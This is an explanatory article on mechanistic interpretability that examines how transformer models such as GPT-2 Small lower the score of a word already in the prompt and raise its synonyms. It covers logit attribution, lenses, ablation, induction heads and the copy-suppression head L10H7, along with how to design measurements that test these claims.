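# How language models suppress a word and promote its synonyms in next-token prediction

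## How a transformer raises or lowers the score of a word

A language model is a program that reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Take this unfinished sentence:

`A synonym of "small" is "`

The right continuation is "little", "tiny" or another near-synonym, not "small". But "small" is already in the text, and language models have strong mechanisms for repeating earlier words. It also fits the required meaning better than any synonym could. A part of the model that favours repetition and a part that favours the right meaning would therefore both raise the score of "small", so something else has to lower it.

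In this section, "small" is the *source word* and "little" is the *synonym*. *Suppression* means lowering a word's score, and *promotion* means raising it. Researchers have found parts of models that do each, many of them in small models such as OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. No published circuit (a set of parts that work together on one task) accounts for the whole behaviour.

### From text to scores

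Models read *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257. A common word is usually one token, and the space before it is part of the token, so " small" and "small" are different tokens, and "Small" is a third. A part of the model that lowers the score of one of these *surface variants* may leave the others unchanged. For rarer words, the number of tokens can also depend on the space. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of " Ralph", which is one token with its space but splits into "R" and "alph" without it.

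Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. At each token's position, the model keeps one long vector, the *residual stream*. It begins as the token's embedding (a learned vector that represents the token), and each layer reads it and adds something to it. Because layers can only add, a later part of the model removes what an earlier part wrote by adding its negative.

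The final vector at the last position is therefore a sum of the starting embedding and the output of every part along the way. To turn it into scores the model multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, which holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$. The raw score of $w$, its *logit*, is the dot product of the final vector with $u_w$. And because the dot product of a sum is the sum of the dot products, the logit splits up by part:

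$$z_w = x_0 \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{heads}} h \cdot u_w + \sum_{\text{MLPs}} m \cdot u_w$$

Here $x_0$ is the embedding, each $h$ is the output of one attention head and each $m$ is the output of one MLP layer (both explained below). Each term is the *direct effect* of one part on one word. If the term is negative, that part suppresses the word. Models rescale the vector before computing scores from it, and the scale depends on the whole vector, so the score is a sum of separate effects only if we treat the scale as a constant for the given prompt. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) covers this in detail.

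The *softmax* function then converts logits into probabilities:

$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so only the differences between logits matter. Suppose the only candidates are "small", "little" and "big", with logits of 3, 2 and 1. Their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. If some part of the model lowers the logit of "small" by 2, "little" rises to 58 per cent although its own logit hasn't changed. "Big" also rises, to 21 per cent, and the ratio between "little" and "big" stays the same. Suppression of the source word can therefore explain why "small" lost, but not why "little" won rather than "big". For that, some part has to raise the logit of "little" relative to that of "big".

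### Attention heads and MLP layers

Each layer contains several *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one. A head is best thought of as two matrices. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a recent survey, describe the split in the standard way: the *QK circuit* (for query and key) determines where the head attends, and the *OV circuit* (for output and value) determines what it transmits from there. In symbols, the head's output at position $i$ is

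$$h_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}$$

where $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ and $a_{ij}$ is the share of attention that position $j$ receives. The shares come out of a softmax of their own, over scores that the QK matrix computes from each pair of positions.

When a head at the end of the sentence attends to "small", it adds $a_{ij}\,(x_j W_{OV}) \cdot u_{\text{small}}$ to the logit of "small". The attention share $a_{ij}$ is never negative, so the sign comes from the OV circuit. If the vector it writes points more than 90 degrees away from the unembedding vector of "small", the dot product is negative and the word's score falls. The QK circuit determines when this happens and how strongly.

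The effect on "little" is less clear. Elhage and colleagues studied heads that copy, in transformers with one attention layer and no MLPs, and found that such a head raises the score of the token it attends to and, to a lesser extent, the scores of similar tokens. A head that crudely wrote the negative of "small" would therefore probably lower the score of "little" too, though by less. To lower "small" and raise "little", a head would have to write a vector with a negative dot product with $u_{\text{small}}$ and a positive one with $u_{\text{little}}$. Such a vector exists as long as the two unembedding vectors do not point in exactly the same direction, but whether trained heads write one is an empirical question.

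Multiplying the embedding matrix, a head's OV matrix and the unembedding matrix gives a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. With 50,000 tokens, the table has about 2.5 billion entries. Each diagonal entry is a token's effect on its own score. In the one-layer models, the diagonal entries were mostly positive, and 10 of 12 heads in one model were copying by a summary measure based on eigenvalues (roughly, whether groups of tokens raise or lower their own scores). Elhage and colleagues also found some heads with large negative eigenvalues, which attend mainly to the current token and which they suspect clear out old information. They warn that the measure is an average, so a matrix whose eigenvalues are all positive can still lower some tokens' own logits. Showing that a head suppresses "small" therefore requires checking the diagonal entry for "small". That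 entry is calculated as if the head's input were the bare embedding, which is true in the first layer but less accurate in later layers.

The other component of each layer is the *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron, also "feed-forward network"), which works on one position at a time. Ferrando and colleagues present it as a kind of memory. Each of its neurons has an input vector that detects a pattern in the residual stream and an output vector that the neuron adds to the stream in proportion to its activation. Like a head's output, the output vector has a dot product with every word's unembedding vector, so a neuron can also promote some words and suppress others. MLPs hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and researchers have found them harder to understand than heads. Zhang and colleagues note that more recent models add a gating matrix to the MLP and encode position differently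 inside attention, but neither change affects the sum above.

### The instruments

*Direct logit attribution* computes the direct effect of every head and MLP on a word's logit to find which effects are large. Researchers often apply it to a difference, such as the logit of "little" minus the logit of "small". This is convenient but ambiguous here, because a part can increase the difference by raising "little", by lowering "small", or by lowering "small" more than it lowers "little".

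The *logit lens* applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it with GPT-2 in *interpreting GPT* (2020). In one example of copying, the prompt used the phrase "when people say plasma" in two successive sentences. The second "plasma" was predictable from the first, but it became the top guess only in the very last layers. The lens can also locate suppression. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses it to find the depth at which models lose a correct answer when counting characters.

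The logit lens is imprecise, though. A word that ranks first at layer 10 may drop out of the top ranks by the last layer, and, as *PatchLens* (2026) points out, information that the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked word. In some models the lens shows little until the later layers. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) got nothing interpretable from it before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, and trained a small correction for each layer instead. The newer Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, corrects each layer by its average effect on the output. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper* reports replicating that paper's core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B. On GPT-2, however, a self-described beginner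 reported in *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* that the plain logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. This is modest work, but it fits the older finding that the logit lens suits GPT-2.

Attribution and lenses only read the model, so learning what a part causes requires changing its output. *Mean ablation* replaces the output with its average over many prompts. If the logit of "small" then rises, the part had been lowering it. (Replacing the output with zeros is simpler but can push the model into states it never normally enters.) *Activation patching* replaces the output with the one from a different prompt. For example, one could run the same sentence with "fast" in place of "small" and insert a head's output from that run into the original run. If the logit of "small" rises and that of "fast" falls,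 the head was suppressing whichever word the sentence contained. Both methods measure the total effect, including how later parts respond. Later parts sometimes compensate for the change, which is called *self-repair* and can make an important head appear to have little effect.

Heads and neurons are also awkward units, since a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large learned set. Many of these directions, or *features*, respond to something recognisable, such as the idea of smallness. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a related method to draw *attribution graphs*, which show how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the final logits on one prompt. The graphs describe a substitute model in which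 features replace the MLPs. The largest substitute for an 18-layer test model matched the original's top prediction on half of a varied set of prompts. Ameisen and colleagues add correction terms to each graph to make the outputs agree exactly. Because the two models could still produce the same output through different mechanisms, they test the graphs by perturbing features in the real model. The graphs also hold attention fixed, so they include what heads write but don't explain why the heads attended where they did.

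### Copying and induction heads

The best-understood candidate for the mechanism that suppression counteracts is the *induction head*. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. Given a sequence of the form A B … A, the head attends to B, the token that followed the previous A, and raises its logit.

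This takes two heads in different layers. The first attends from each token to the one before it and copies that token's identity forward, so the position of B also records that A came before it. The second, the induction head itself, attends from the later A to B's position because of this record, and its OV circuit copies B into the prediction. One layer isn't enough, because B's position holds no information about A until the first head has acted.

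The synonym prompt has this form. Its last token is an opening quotation mark, which also appeared earlier in the prompt, followed by "small". An induction head that follows the rule will therefore raise the score of "small", even though the answer should be a different word.

The extent of this copying in large models is less certain. Olsson and colleagues had strong causal evidence for the role of induction heads in small attention-only models, but mostly correlational evidence in large ones. They also argue that the same heads do "fuzzy" matching, in which similar tokens count as matches. Copying may also depend on more than a few heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) cites earlier work in which copying capacity fell almost linearly as researchers pruned heads one at a time, starting with the weakest copiers. Some heads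 counteract copying through *copy suppression*, in which they attend to an earlier token that the model is about to repeat and lower its logit.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied induction in a production model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, by breaking attention scores down into contributions from pairs of features. Given the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". When they removed the feature for "name of an aunt or uncle" from the information the relevant heads could match on at "Sally", the model stopped copying the name and predicted generic aunts' names instead. They had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads to produce this effect. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, intervening on fewer than half as many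 was enough, which suggests that self-repair accounts for much of the difference.

The same paper studies a prompt similar to the "small" one, `Le contraire de "petit" est "` ("The opposite of 'small' is", in French), which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "grand". When Kamath and colleagues damped the features for "opposite" in the heads that turn smallness into largeness, the model began to predict "petit" itself along with synonyms such as "peu" and "faible". The source word and its synonyms thus rose together. To answer the synonym question correctly, a model has to score the synonyms above the source word, and the experiment did not test how it might do that.

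## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

The statement that a model suppresses a word and promotes its synonyms makes two claims, and output probabilities can't separate them. Suppose a prompt contains "big" and the model considers only "big", "large" and "red" as the next word, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Some component lowers the logit of "big" by 2 and leaves the other two unchanged. The softmax weight of "big" shrinks by a factor of about 7.4, to 0.068, so the three weights now add up to 0.568. Dividing by that total gives 0.12 for "big", 0.35 for "large" and 0.53 for "red", so "large" becomes more likely even though its logit hasn't changed.

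As in the earlier example with "small", the probabilities of the remaining words keep the same ratio. The probability of "large" nearly doubles, but that of "red" grows by the same factor, even though the model promoted neither word. The claim therefore has to be about logits, and it has to compare the synonyms with other words whose probabilities would rise just as much when the probability of "big" falls.

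### Choosing a measure

Taking logarithms of the probabilities doesn't solve the problem, since "large" and "red" both gain 0.57 in log-probability. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) list this flaw of the measure in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. They explain that a word's log-probability can rise because its own logit rose or because other leading logits fell, and that these two changes probably have different mechanisms.

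*Forbidden Facts* (2023) proposes log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, as a measure of how much the prediction of one word has changed. Raising a word's probability from 99 to 99.9999 per cent requires adding 9.22 to its logit. This raises its log-probability by only 0.01, but its log-odds by the full 9.22. In the example above, the log-odds of "big" correctly fall by exactly 2, so log-odds are a good measure of suppression. However, log-odds are a bad measure of promotion, because those of "large" and "red" rise by 0.78 and 0.96 even though their logits did not change.

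Raw logits have a different weakness: since only the differences between them matter, a component that raised every logit equally would appear to promote the synonym. Subtracting the average effect on a set of control words removes this problem. If $\Delta_w$ is a component's direct effect on the logit of word $w$, and a bar means the average over a group of words, then the claim is

$$\Delta_{\text{source}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{control}} < 0 \quad\text{and}\quad \bar\Delta_{\text{synonym}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{control}} > 0.$$

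In the example, with "red" as the control, the two values are −2 and 0. The component suppresses "big" and doesn't promote "large".

The synonym's logit minus the source word's is ambiguous on its own. Heimersheim and Nanda trust logit differences more than any other measure, but they too advise checking each word separately. They also describe a false positive in which an intervention that simply damages the model pushes its predictions towards uniform, making the most probable wrong answer less likely. In the synonym task that answer is often the source word, so damage can look like suppression. The second inequality partly guards against this because synonyms usually start well above the unrelated control words. Damage should pull them down towards the controls, whereas promotion moves them further away.

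Probabilities are still worth recording alongside logits. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions, uses both measures. Logits reveal components that demote an answer. This effect can disappear after the softmax, because a demoted word and an average word both have probabilities near zero. Probabilities help distinguish a change in the words of interest from a shift across the whole vocabulary. If a search has to rely on one measure, it shouldn't be probability, because half of this claim is about a negative component, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) argues that probability can overlook such components.

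### Which words to score

Two words are too few. Six groups cover the main ways in which the claim could be false:

| Group | Examples for "small" | Reason to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Source word | "small" | Tests the suppression half |
| Surface variants | "Small", "smaller" | Show whether the suppression covers the word or only one token |
| Synonyms | "little", "tiny" | Test the promotion half |
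| Antonyms | "big", "large" | Occur in the same contexts as the synonyms, with the opposite meaning |
| Category mates | "old", "heavy" | Rise if the component promotes adjectives in general |
| Unrelated words | "music", "north" | Give the baseline |

The antonyms are the group most likely to show that a claim is false. "Happy" and "sad" both appear with "person", "feeling" and "day", so a model that learns words from their contexts will treat them as similar. *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) calls this the distributional paradox of antonyms. If a component raises "big" as much as "little" when the source word is "small", it promotes words about size rather than synonyms.

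The unrelated words should be about as frequent as the synonyms. In a regression on 2,710 pairs of uses with the same meaning, *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (2022) found that each doubling of a word's frequency was associated with a cosine about 0.01 lower. Cosine measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. At that rate, a word a thousand times as common would have a cosine about 0.1 lower. The length of the vectors matters too, because a logit is a dot product and a short unembedding vector gives small effects whatever the component does. In GPT-2 Small, function words such as "of" and "the" tend to have short unembedding vectors, which makes them poor controls for adjectives.

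Using one source word's synonyms as controls for another matches synonyms and controls on everything at once. Luisto (2026), in *A visual observation on the geometry of UMAP projections*, used a similar method because the words in a list of antonyms might differ from those in a list of synonyms for reasons unrelated to the pairing. He built control pairs by shuffling each list, which kept the words but broke the relation. Here, "quick" and "rapid" can serve as synonyms when the source word is "fast" and as controls when it is "small". Over a whole set of prompts, every word then appears in both roles, so differences in frequency, vector length and part of speech largely cancel.

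### Building the synonym list

Whether two words are synonyms depends on the sentence. "Minor" can replace "small" in "a small mistake" but not in "a small house". A thesaurus on its own also lacks synonyms for many words. *Conceptizer* (Zheng and Shani, 2026) collected words for a method that trains models to predict meanings as well as tokens. WordNet, the standard lexical database of English, had single-word synonyms for only 21 per cent of them.

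Their procedure for building lists is a useful template. For each occurrence of a word, one language model proposes replacements after reading the sentence, while a second model and WordNet propose candidates from the word and its part of speech alone. Another model, the judge, then reads the sentence and keeps the candidates that could replace the word without changing the meaning or the grammatical form. For "safety" in the phrase "sun safety tips", the two models and WordNet proposed 43 candidates. Over three runs, the judge kept "protection" three times, "prevention" twice and "care" once. It rejected "security" in all three runs, although it accepted that word in 22 of the 25 sentences containing "safety".

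Zheng and Shani keep any candidate that the judge accepts at least once, which makes sense for training, where it is important not to miss synonyms. A test of the present claim should instead exclude words that are barely synonyms, because they blur the line between the synonyms and the controls. Requiring all three votes would leave only "protection" in this example, so a strict test needs many source words, each with a short list. It is also better not to take the synonyms from the model under study, since it may well produce words that it already scores highly. A prompt like `A synonym of "small" is "` has no context to show which sense is meant, so a correct list has to include synonyms for every common sense of the word.

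Tokenisation removes many of the remaining candidates. Of the word occurrences that Zheng and Shani collected, 76.5 per cent involved a word that Llama's tokeniser splits into several pieces. The direct effect at one position concerns only the next token, which for such a word is its first piece, and unrelated words often share that piece. In Zheng and Shani's vocabulary, the token for "care" begins eight words, including "careen" and "carefree". As a control, they also trained models on deliberately mismatched synonyms. These models raised the probability of common first pieces such as "un-" and "re-" but lost the gain on the rest of the word, so scoring only first tokens would have shown a false improvement.

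The simplest remedy is to keep only synonyms and controls that are single tokens. The check has to use each word as it would appear in the prompt. In the synonym prompt, the answer follows a quotation mark with no space, and Llama's tokeniser splits even "safety" into two tokens in that form. Of the words in Zheng and Shani's vocabulary, about 24,000 are single tokens in the Falcon3 models and fewer than 15,000 in Llama, so filtering the same list leaves different words for different models.

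### Why lowering a word tends to lower its synonyms

The groups matter because the unembedding vectors of related words overlap. As an illustration, take a source word $s$ and a synonym $t$ whose unembedding vectors both have length 1 and have a cosine of 0.52. (The figure is borrowed from McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, who measured it in GPT-2 Small between words and their surface variants, not their synonyms.) Each vector can then be written as a shared part plus a part of its own:

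$$u_s = g + a, \qquad u_t = g + b$$

Here $g$, $a$ and $b$ are at right angles to one another. The shared part $g$ has squared length 0.52, and $a$ and $b$ each have squared length 0.48.

The crudest way to suppress the source word is to write $-u_s$. This changes the logit of $s$ by −1 and that of $t$ by −0.52. An unrelated word whose vector is at right angles to both of theirs keeps the same logit, so the synonym becomes less likely relative to it. In the opening example, lowering the logit of "big" by 2 this way would also lower that of "large" by 1.04. The probabilities would then be 0.15 for "big", 0.16 for "large" and 0.68 for "red". "Large" is now more likely than "big" even though its probability has fallen from 0.20, so the ranking of the two words shouldn't be treated as evidence of promotion.

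Now suppose that a component has to change the source word by −1 and the synonym by +0.5. If it writes a multiple $\alpha$ of the shared part and a multiple $\beta$ of the source word's own part, the two effects are

$$\Delta_t = 0.52\,\alpha = 0.5, \qquad \Delta_s = 0.52\,\alpha + 0.48\,\beta = -1,$$

so $\alpha \approx 0.96$ and $\beta \approx -3.1$. The component adds roughly one copy of what the words have in common and subtracts three copies of what is peculiar to the source word. Alternatively, it could ignore the shared part as such and write −1.73 times the source word's vector plus 1.40 times the synonym's. The effects on the two words are the same, but an antonym with the same shared part would tell the two methods apart:

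| What the component writes | Source word | Synonym | Antonym | Length of the vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The negative of the source word | −1 | −0.52 | −0.52 | 1.0 |
| The shared part, minus the source word's own part | −1 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 2.3 |
| The synonym, minus the source word | −1 | +0.5 | −0.17 | 1.6 |

Writing the part that synonyms share needs a longer vector and promotes every word with that part, including the wrong ones. But one direction works for a whole family of synonyms, whereas the other method needs a separate direction for each synonym.

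### What is known about the geometry

How far the illustration applies depends on what a word shares with its synonyms but not with its antonyms. *Probability Signature* (2025), which trained models on different parts of a large text collection, found that the similarity between words' unembedding vectors tracks the similarity of the tokens that come before those words. This fits the training objective, because a word's unembedding vector has to give the word a high score in contexts where it comes next. Words that fit the same slot should therefore share part of their vectors, even if they are antonyms. For example, "small", "little" and "big" all fit after "a very".

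Measurements of other kinds of embedding give similar results. Luisto compared synonym and antonym pairs in the older word2vec and GloVe embeddings, in BERT and in two of OpenAI's embedding models. The distributions of cosines he plotted looked much the same for synonyms as for antonyms. He also reviews earlier studies in which researchers looked for a single direction of oppositeness and didn't find one. One of those studies suggests that antonyms differ in only a few respects, which vary from pair to pair.

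A synonym's cosine also has to be compared with the cosine between random words. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs drawn from about 80,000 words and found that even random pairs had high cosines in several large models, including Llama. Most of the models tested separated semantically related pairs from random ones poorly. If unrelated words have a cosine of 0.3 with "small", then subtracting the vector of "small" lowers their scores by 0.3, and a synonym with a cosine of 0.52 loses only 0.22 relative to them.

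Two studies from 2026 seem at first to disagree. Both trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property from a model's internal vectors. Diera and Scherp gave models prompts such as "The word A relates to B" and used a linear probe to sort the pairs into synonyms, antonyms, more general terms, more specific terms and random pairs. In Llama 3.1 8B, the probe's best accuracy was 98 per cent for antonyms and 74 per cent for synonyms. In GPT-2, it was 73 and 54 per cent. Synonymy was the hardest relation to identify in all three models tested, and the signal was stronger in the MLPs than in attention.

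Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) got much weaker results with the same Llama model in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*. They took the final-layer vectors of two words from different sentences and measured how much better a probe did than one trained on random vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the gain was 0.10 for synonyms, 0.15 for antonyms and 0.46 for unrelated words. They suggest that synonyms may have scored so low because the study excluded pairs like "bird" and "birds".

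The most likely explanation for the gap is that Diera and Scherp's models processed both words together and could compute the relation, while Cao and colleagues' probe had to detect it from the positions of two separately computed vectors. If so, the synonyms of "small" aren't simply stored in a region that a component could point to. Neither study shows what happens when a model produces a synonym, and Diera and Scherp explicitly limit their causal claims to the probe.

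Most of this work used hidden states or general-purpose embeddings, so anyone testing a particular model should first compute the cosines between its own unembedding vectors, which requires only the weights. True synonyms may well have lower cosines than surface variants do. That would reduce the side effects of suppression but leave more of the promotion to explain. With a cosine of 0.2 instead of 0.52, crude suppression of the source word would lower the synonym's logit by only 0.2, but a component that used the shared part would need 2.5 copies of it to raise that logit by 0.5.

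### Four designs that would give the same answer

At least four designs would let "little" beat "small", and they predict different measurements.

The most modest version of the claim is that the model only suppresses the word. McDougall and colleagues describe a case in which lowering the score of "love" after "All's fair in love and" can make "war" more probable without anything new promoting "war". If synonyms work the same way, removing the suppressing component should change the probabilities of "little" and of the controls by the same factor. If the component writes the crude negative of "small", removing it should raise "little" relative to the controls. Either result means that the second inequality fails and that something other than this component made "little" a good candidate.

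A single attention head could instead both suppress the word and promote its synonym. When it attends to "small", its OV circuit would produce a vector that lowers the logit of "small" and raises the logit of "little". Both effects scale with the head's attention to "small", so their ratio should stay fixed. They should also come from the same position, so this explanation is wrong if the head lowers "small" when it attends to that word but raises "little" when it attends to the word "synonym".

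In another design, earlier layers promote the meaning by raising "small", "little" and "tiny" together, and a later component removes "small". This predicts that the source word rises before it falls, which the logit lens might show, and that disabling the later component makes the model answer "small". If the later component writes the negative of "small", it also lowers "little". By the arithmetic above, the earlier layers then have to raise both words by about 2.1 to leave final effects of −1 on "small" and +0.5 on "little". If the later component removes only the part specific to "small", a rise of 0.5 is enough.

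Finally, the word "synonym" in the prompt could create a signal that changes how later components behave. The signal might redirect a head's attention, or it might leave attention unchanged and alter what an MLP retrieves for "small". Its direct effect on either word would be close to zero, and "small" might never become a leading candidate, in which case nothing would need to remove it. If such a signal exists, replacing "synonym" with "antonym" should change the output of the later components. If the answer still changes when the replacement is repeated with attention frozen, the signal is affecting what the model retrieves and not only where it attends.

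These designs can be combined. For example, a "synonym" signal could switch on a head that both suppresses the word and promotes its synonyms. The two effects could also be independent, with one component lowering "small" whenever it has just appeared and another raising "little" whenever the context is about size. Both inequalities would then hold for the model as a whole but for no single component. Disabling either component would leave the other's effect intact, so it would be wrong to describe the pair as one mechanism.

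## Finding what lowers the word

The best-understood component that suppresses a word already in the text is L10H7, an attention head in GPT-2 Small. The name means head 7 of layer 10, with both numbers counted from zero, so layer 10 is the second-to-last of twelve. McDougall and colleagues first described the head in October 2023 and published the final version of *Copy Suppression* in November 2024, with the same main figures. Their evidence is about suppressing a word, but it also matters for promoting synonyms because the head suppresses some related words too.

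### Heads that seemed to work against the model

Researchers had already found heads like this on two tasks where lowering the word made the answer worse. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 Small finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer here is "Mary", and the model scores the correct name above the other one 99.3 per cent of the time. To find the heads responsible, they replaced each head's direct contribution to the logits with the one it makes when the sentence contains three unrelated names.

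This replacement sharply reduced the lead of "Mary" over "John" for L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, the *name mover heads*, which attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. For L10H7 and L11H10, it increased the lead, so these two heads had been reducing the right answer's lead. Wang and colleagues named them *negative name mover heads* and suggested that they help the model hedge against confident mistakes.

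The negative heads are copying heads with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV matrix, flipped the sign of the result and checked whether the same name was among the five highest-scoring tokens. It was 98 per cent of the time for the negative heads and 12 per cent of the time for an average head.

The other forerunner came from Olsson and colleagues' work on induction heads. In repeated sequences, some heads attend to the token that an induction head would copy, but they lower its logit instead of raising it. McDougall and colleagues call these *anti-induction heads*.

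McDougall and colleagues suspected that both tasks showed the same behaviour. They scored heads from several model families on how much each lowered the correct name in Wang's sentences and the repeated token in random sequences. Among heads that lowered both, the two scores were strongly correlated, and L10H7 ranked first on each. Random sequences contain no grammar or indirect objects, so the head can't depend on either.

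### The three steps

McDougall and colleagues define copy suppression by three steps. In their example, the model has read "All's fair in love and":

1. Earlier layers predict that "love" will come next, because it has already appeared.
2. At the position of "and", L10H7 attends back to "love".
3. The head writes a vector that lowers the logit of "love".

The attention in step 2 depends on the prediction in step 1, not just on the word being in the text. McDougall and colleagues tested this on Wang's sentences by giving the negative heads the name movers' output for unrelated names in place of the original output. The negative heads normally attend much more to the right name than to the wrong one. After the replacement, the difference in attention was only 0.08 for L10H7 and 0.0006 for L11H10. *Mechanistic Tomography* (2026) measured interactions between groups of heads on the same task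 and also ranked the one between the name movers and the negative heads first.

To see whether the three steps describe the head's work on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues used OpenWebText, an open copy of the kind of data GPT-2 was trained on. They looked for places where ablating the head made the model worse at predicting the next token. The 5 per cent of places where the head had the greatest effect accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from these and counted a case as copy suppression if it met three conditions:

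- The logit lens, applied just before the head, showed a token from the context among the model's ten most likely next tokens.
- That token was one of the two to which the head attended most.
- It was also among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

Eighty per cent of the sampled cases met all three conditions. In one case, the text read "successfully stopped cocaine and", the earlier layers predicted "cocaine" again, and the correct next word was "alcohol".

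The same conditions work as a first check on the synonym prompt, `A synonym of "small" is "`. If "small" isn't among the leading candidates before layer 10, copy suppression is a poor explanation for its low score, even if L10H7 lowers it a little. McDougall and colleagues don't explain when the head acts strongly or weakly. In Wang's sentences, the head lowers the right name's score, but not by enough to change the model's answer.

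### The evidence in the weights

Prompts show what a head did in particular cases, whereas its weights can be checked for the whole vocabulary. For the OV circuit, McDougall and colleagues computed

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E),$$

where $W_E$ is the embedding matrix, $\mathrm{MLP}_0$ is the first MLP layer and $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix. This is the table of 2.5 billion entries from the first section, except that the input is the first MLP's output rather than the bare embedding. GPT-2 Small's later layers seem to rely on that output to identify tokens. When McDougall and colleagues deleted the bare embedding from the residual stream just after the first MLP, the model's average loss (its prediction error) fell slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044.

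Each column of the matrix gives the change in every logit when the head attends only to one token, and the diagonal entry is the change in that token's own logit. For 84.70 per cent of tokens, the diagonal entry was among the ten most negative of the 50,257 in its column, and for 98.86 per cent it was in the most negative 5 per cent. In 78.24 per cent of the cases in real text where the head gave a token more than 10 per cent of its attention, that token's logit was among the ten that the head lowered most.

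The corresponding matrix for the QK circuit is

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E).$$

Each entry in this matrix is the attention score between a token the model is predicting (the row) and a token in the context (the column). The diagonal entry, where the two tokens are the same, was the largest in its row for 95.72 per cent of tokens. So when the residual stream contains a pure prediction of "small", the head gives "small" a higher attention score than any other token it could attend to.

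A strong diagonal could also come from a head that matches the current token to its earlier copies, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding. To rule this out, McDougall and colleagues replaced the predicted token's unembedding vector with the representation of a token that is present. The median rank of the matching token worsened from 1 to about 78. L3H0, a head that does attend to earlier copies of the current token, showed the opposite pattern, with a median rank of 2 for a present token and about 1,900 for a predicted one.

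On real prompts, L10H7's attention depends on more than which tokens the model predicts. McDougall and colleagues took the tokens to which the head attended most, in the cases where the head mattered most, and reduced its query to the direction that represents a prediction of each token. In many cases, the attention fell considerably. They don't know what the rest of the query represents, but in Wang's sentences it contributed slightly more than the prediction did. If the word "synonym" in a prompt makes this head attend more strongly to "small", the signal could be in that unexplained part, but no one has looked for it there.

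### How much of the head this explains

McDougall and colleagues also tried to measure how much of L10H7's behaviour is copy suppression. Using what they call *copy-suppression-preserving ablation*, they removed everything the head does except the three steps and measured how much of its effect on the predictions was left.

Recall that a head's output is a sum of vectors, one from each token it attends to. The ablation changes this sum in two ways. It keeps the vectors from only 5 per cent of the tokens in the context, those that the model considers most likely to come next, and replaces the others with their averages. From each vector it keeps, it takes only the part that lowers the token's own logit. If $r_S$ is the vector from token $S$, $a_S$ is the attention on it and $\hat u_S$ is its unembedding vector scaled to length 1, then what remains of that token's contribution is

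$$a_S\, \min(0,\; r_S \cdot \hat u_S)\, \hat u_S.$$

The measure of success is the *KL divergence*, $\sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, which compares the normal probabilities $p$ with the probabilities $q$ after an ablation and is zero if they are identical. As a baseline, McDougall and colleagues replaced the head's whole direct effect with its average. The share of the effect explained is then

$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{preserving}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}},$$

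where each $\overline{D}$ is the average divergence over OpenWebText. The result was 76.9 per cent. It rose to 88.1 per cent in the hundredth of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most. Other versions of the test gave different figures:

| What remains of the head | Measure | Effect explained |
|---|---|---|
| Only the part that lowers each token's own logit | KL divergence | 81.1% |
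| Only the contributions of strongly predicted tokens | KL divergence | 95.2% |
| Both restrictions | KL divergence | 76.9% |
| Both restrictions | Net change in loss | 82% |
| Both restrictions | Absolute change in loss | 45% |
| Attention based only on the prediction of each token; output unrestricted | KL divergence | 25% |
| The same, with related forms and fitted adjustments | KL divergence | 61% |

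The gap between 82 and 45 per cent arises because effects in different cases cancel out in the average. If a head lowers the loss by 0.3 in one place and raises it by 0.2 in another, its net effect is a reduction of 0.1, but its absolute effects total 0.5. L10H7 makes the prediction worse almost as often as it makes it better, so an account of the head can get its average effect right while missing much of its effect in individual cases. McDougall and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the many cases in which the head helps little.

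When McDougall and colleagues ran the same ablation on the other heads in the last three layers, many scored above 50 per cent, though none matched L10H7's 76.9 per cent. That score is therefore less impressive than it sounds, and a score of 55 per cent would barely distinguish a newly found head from the others.

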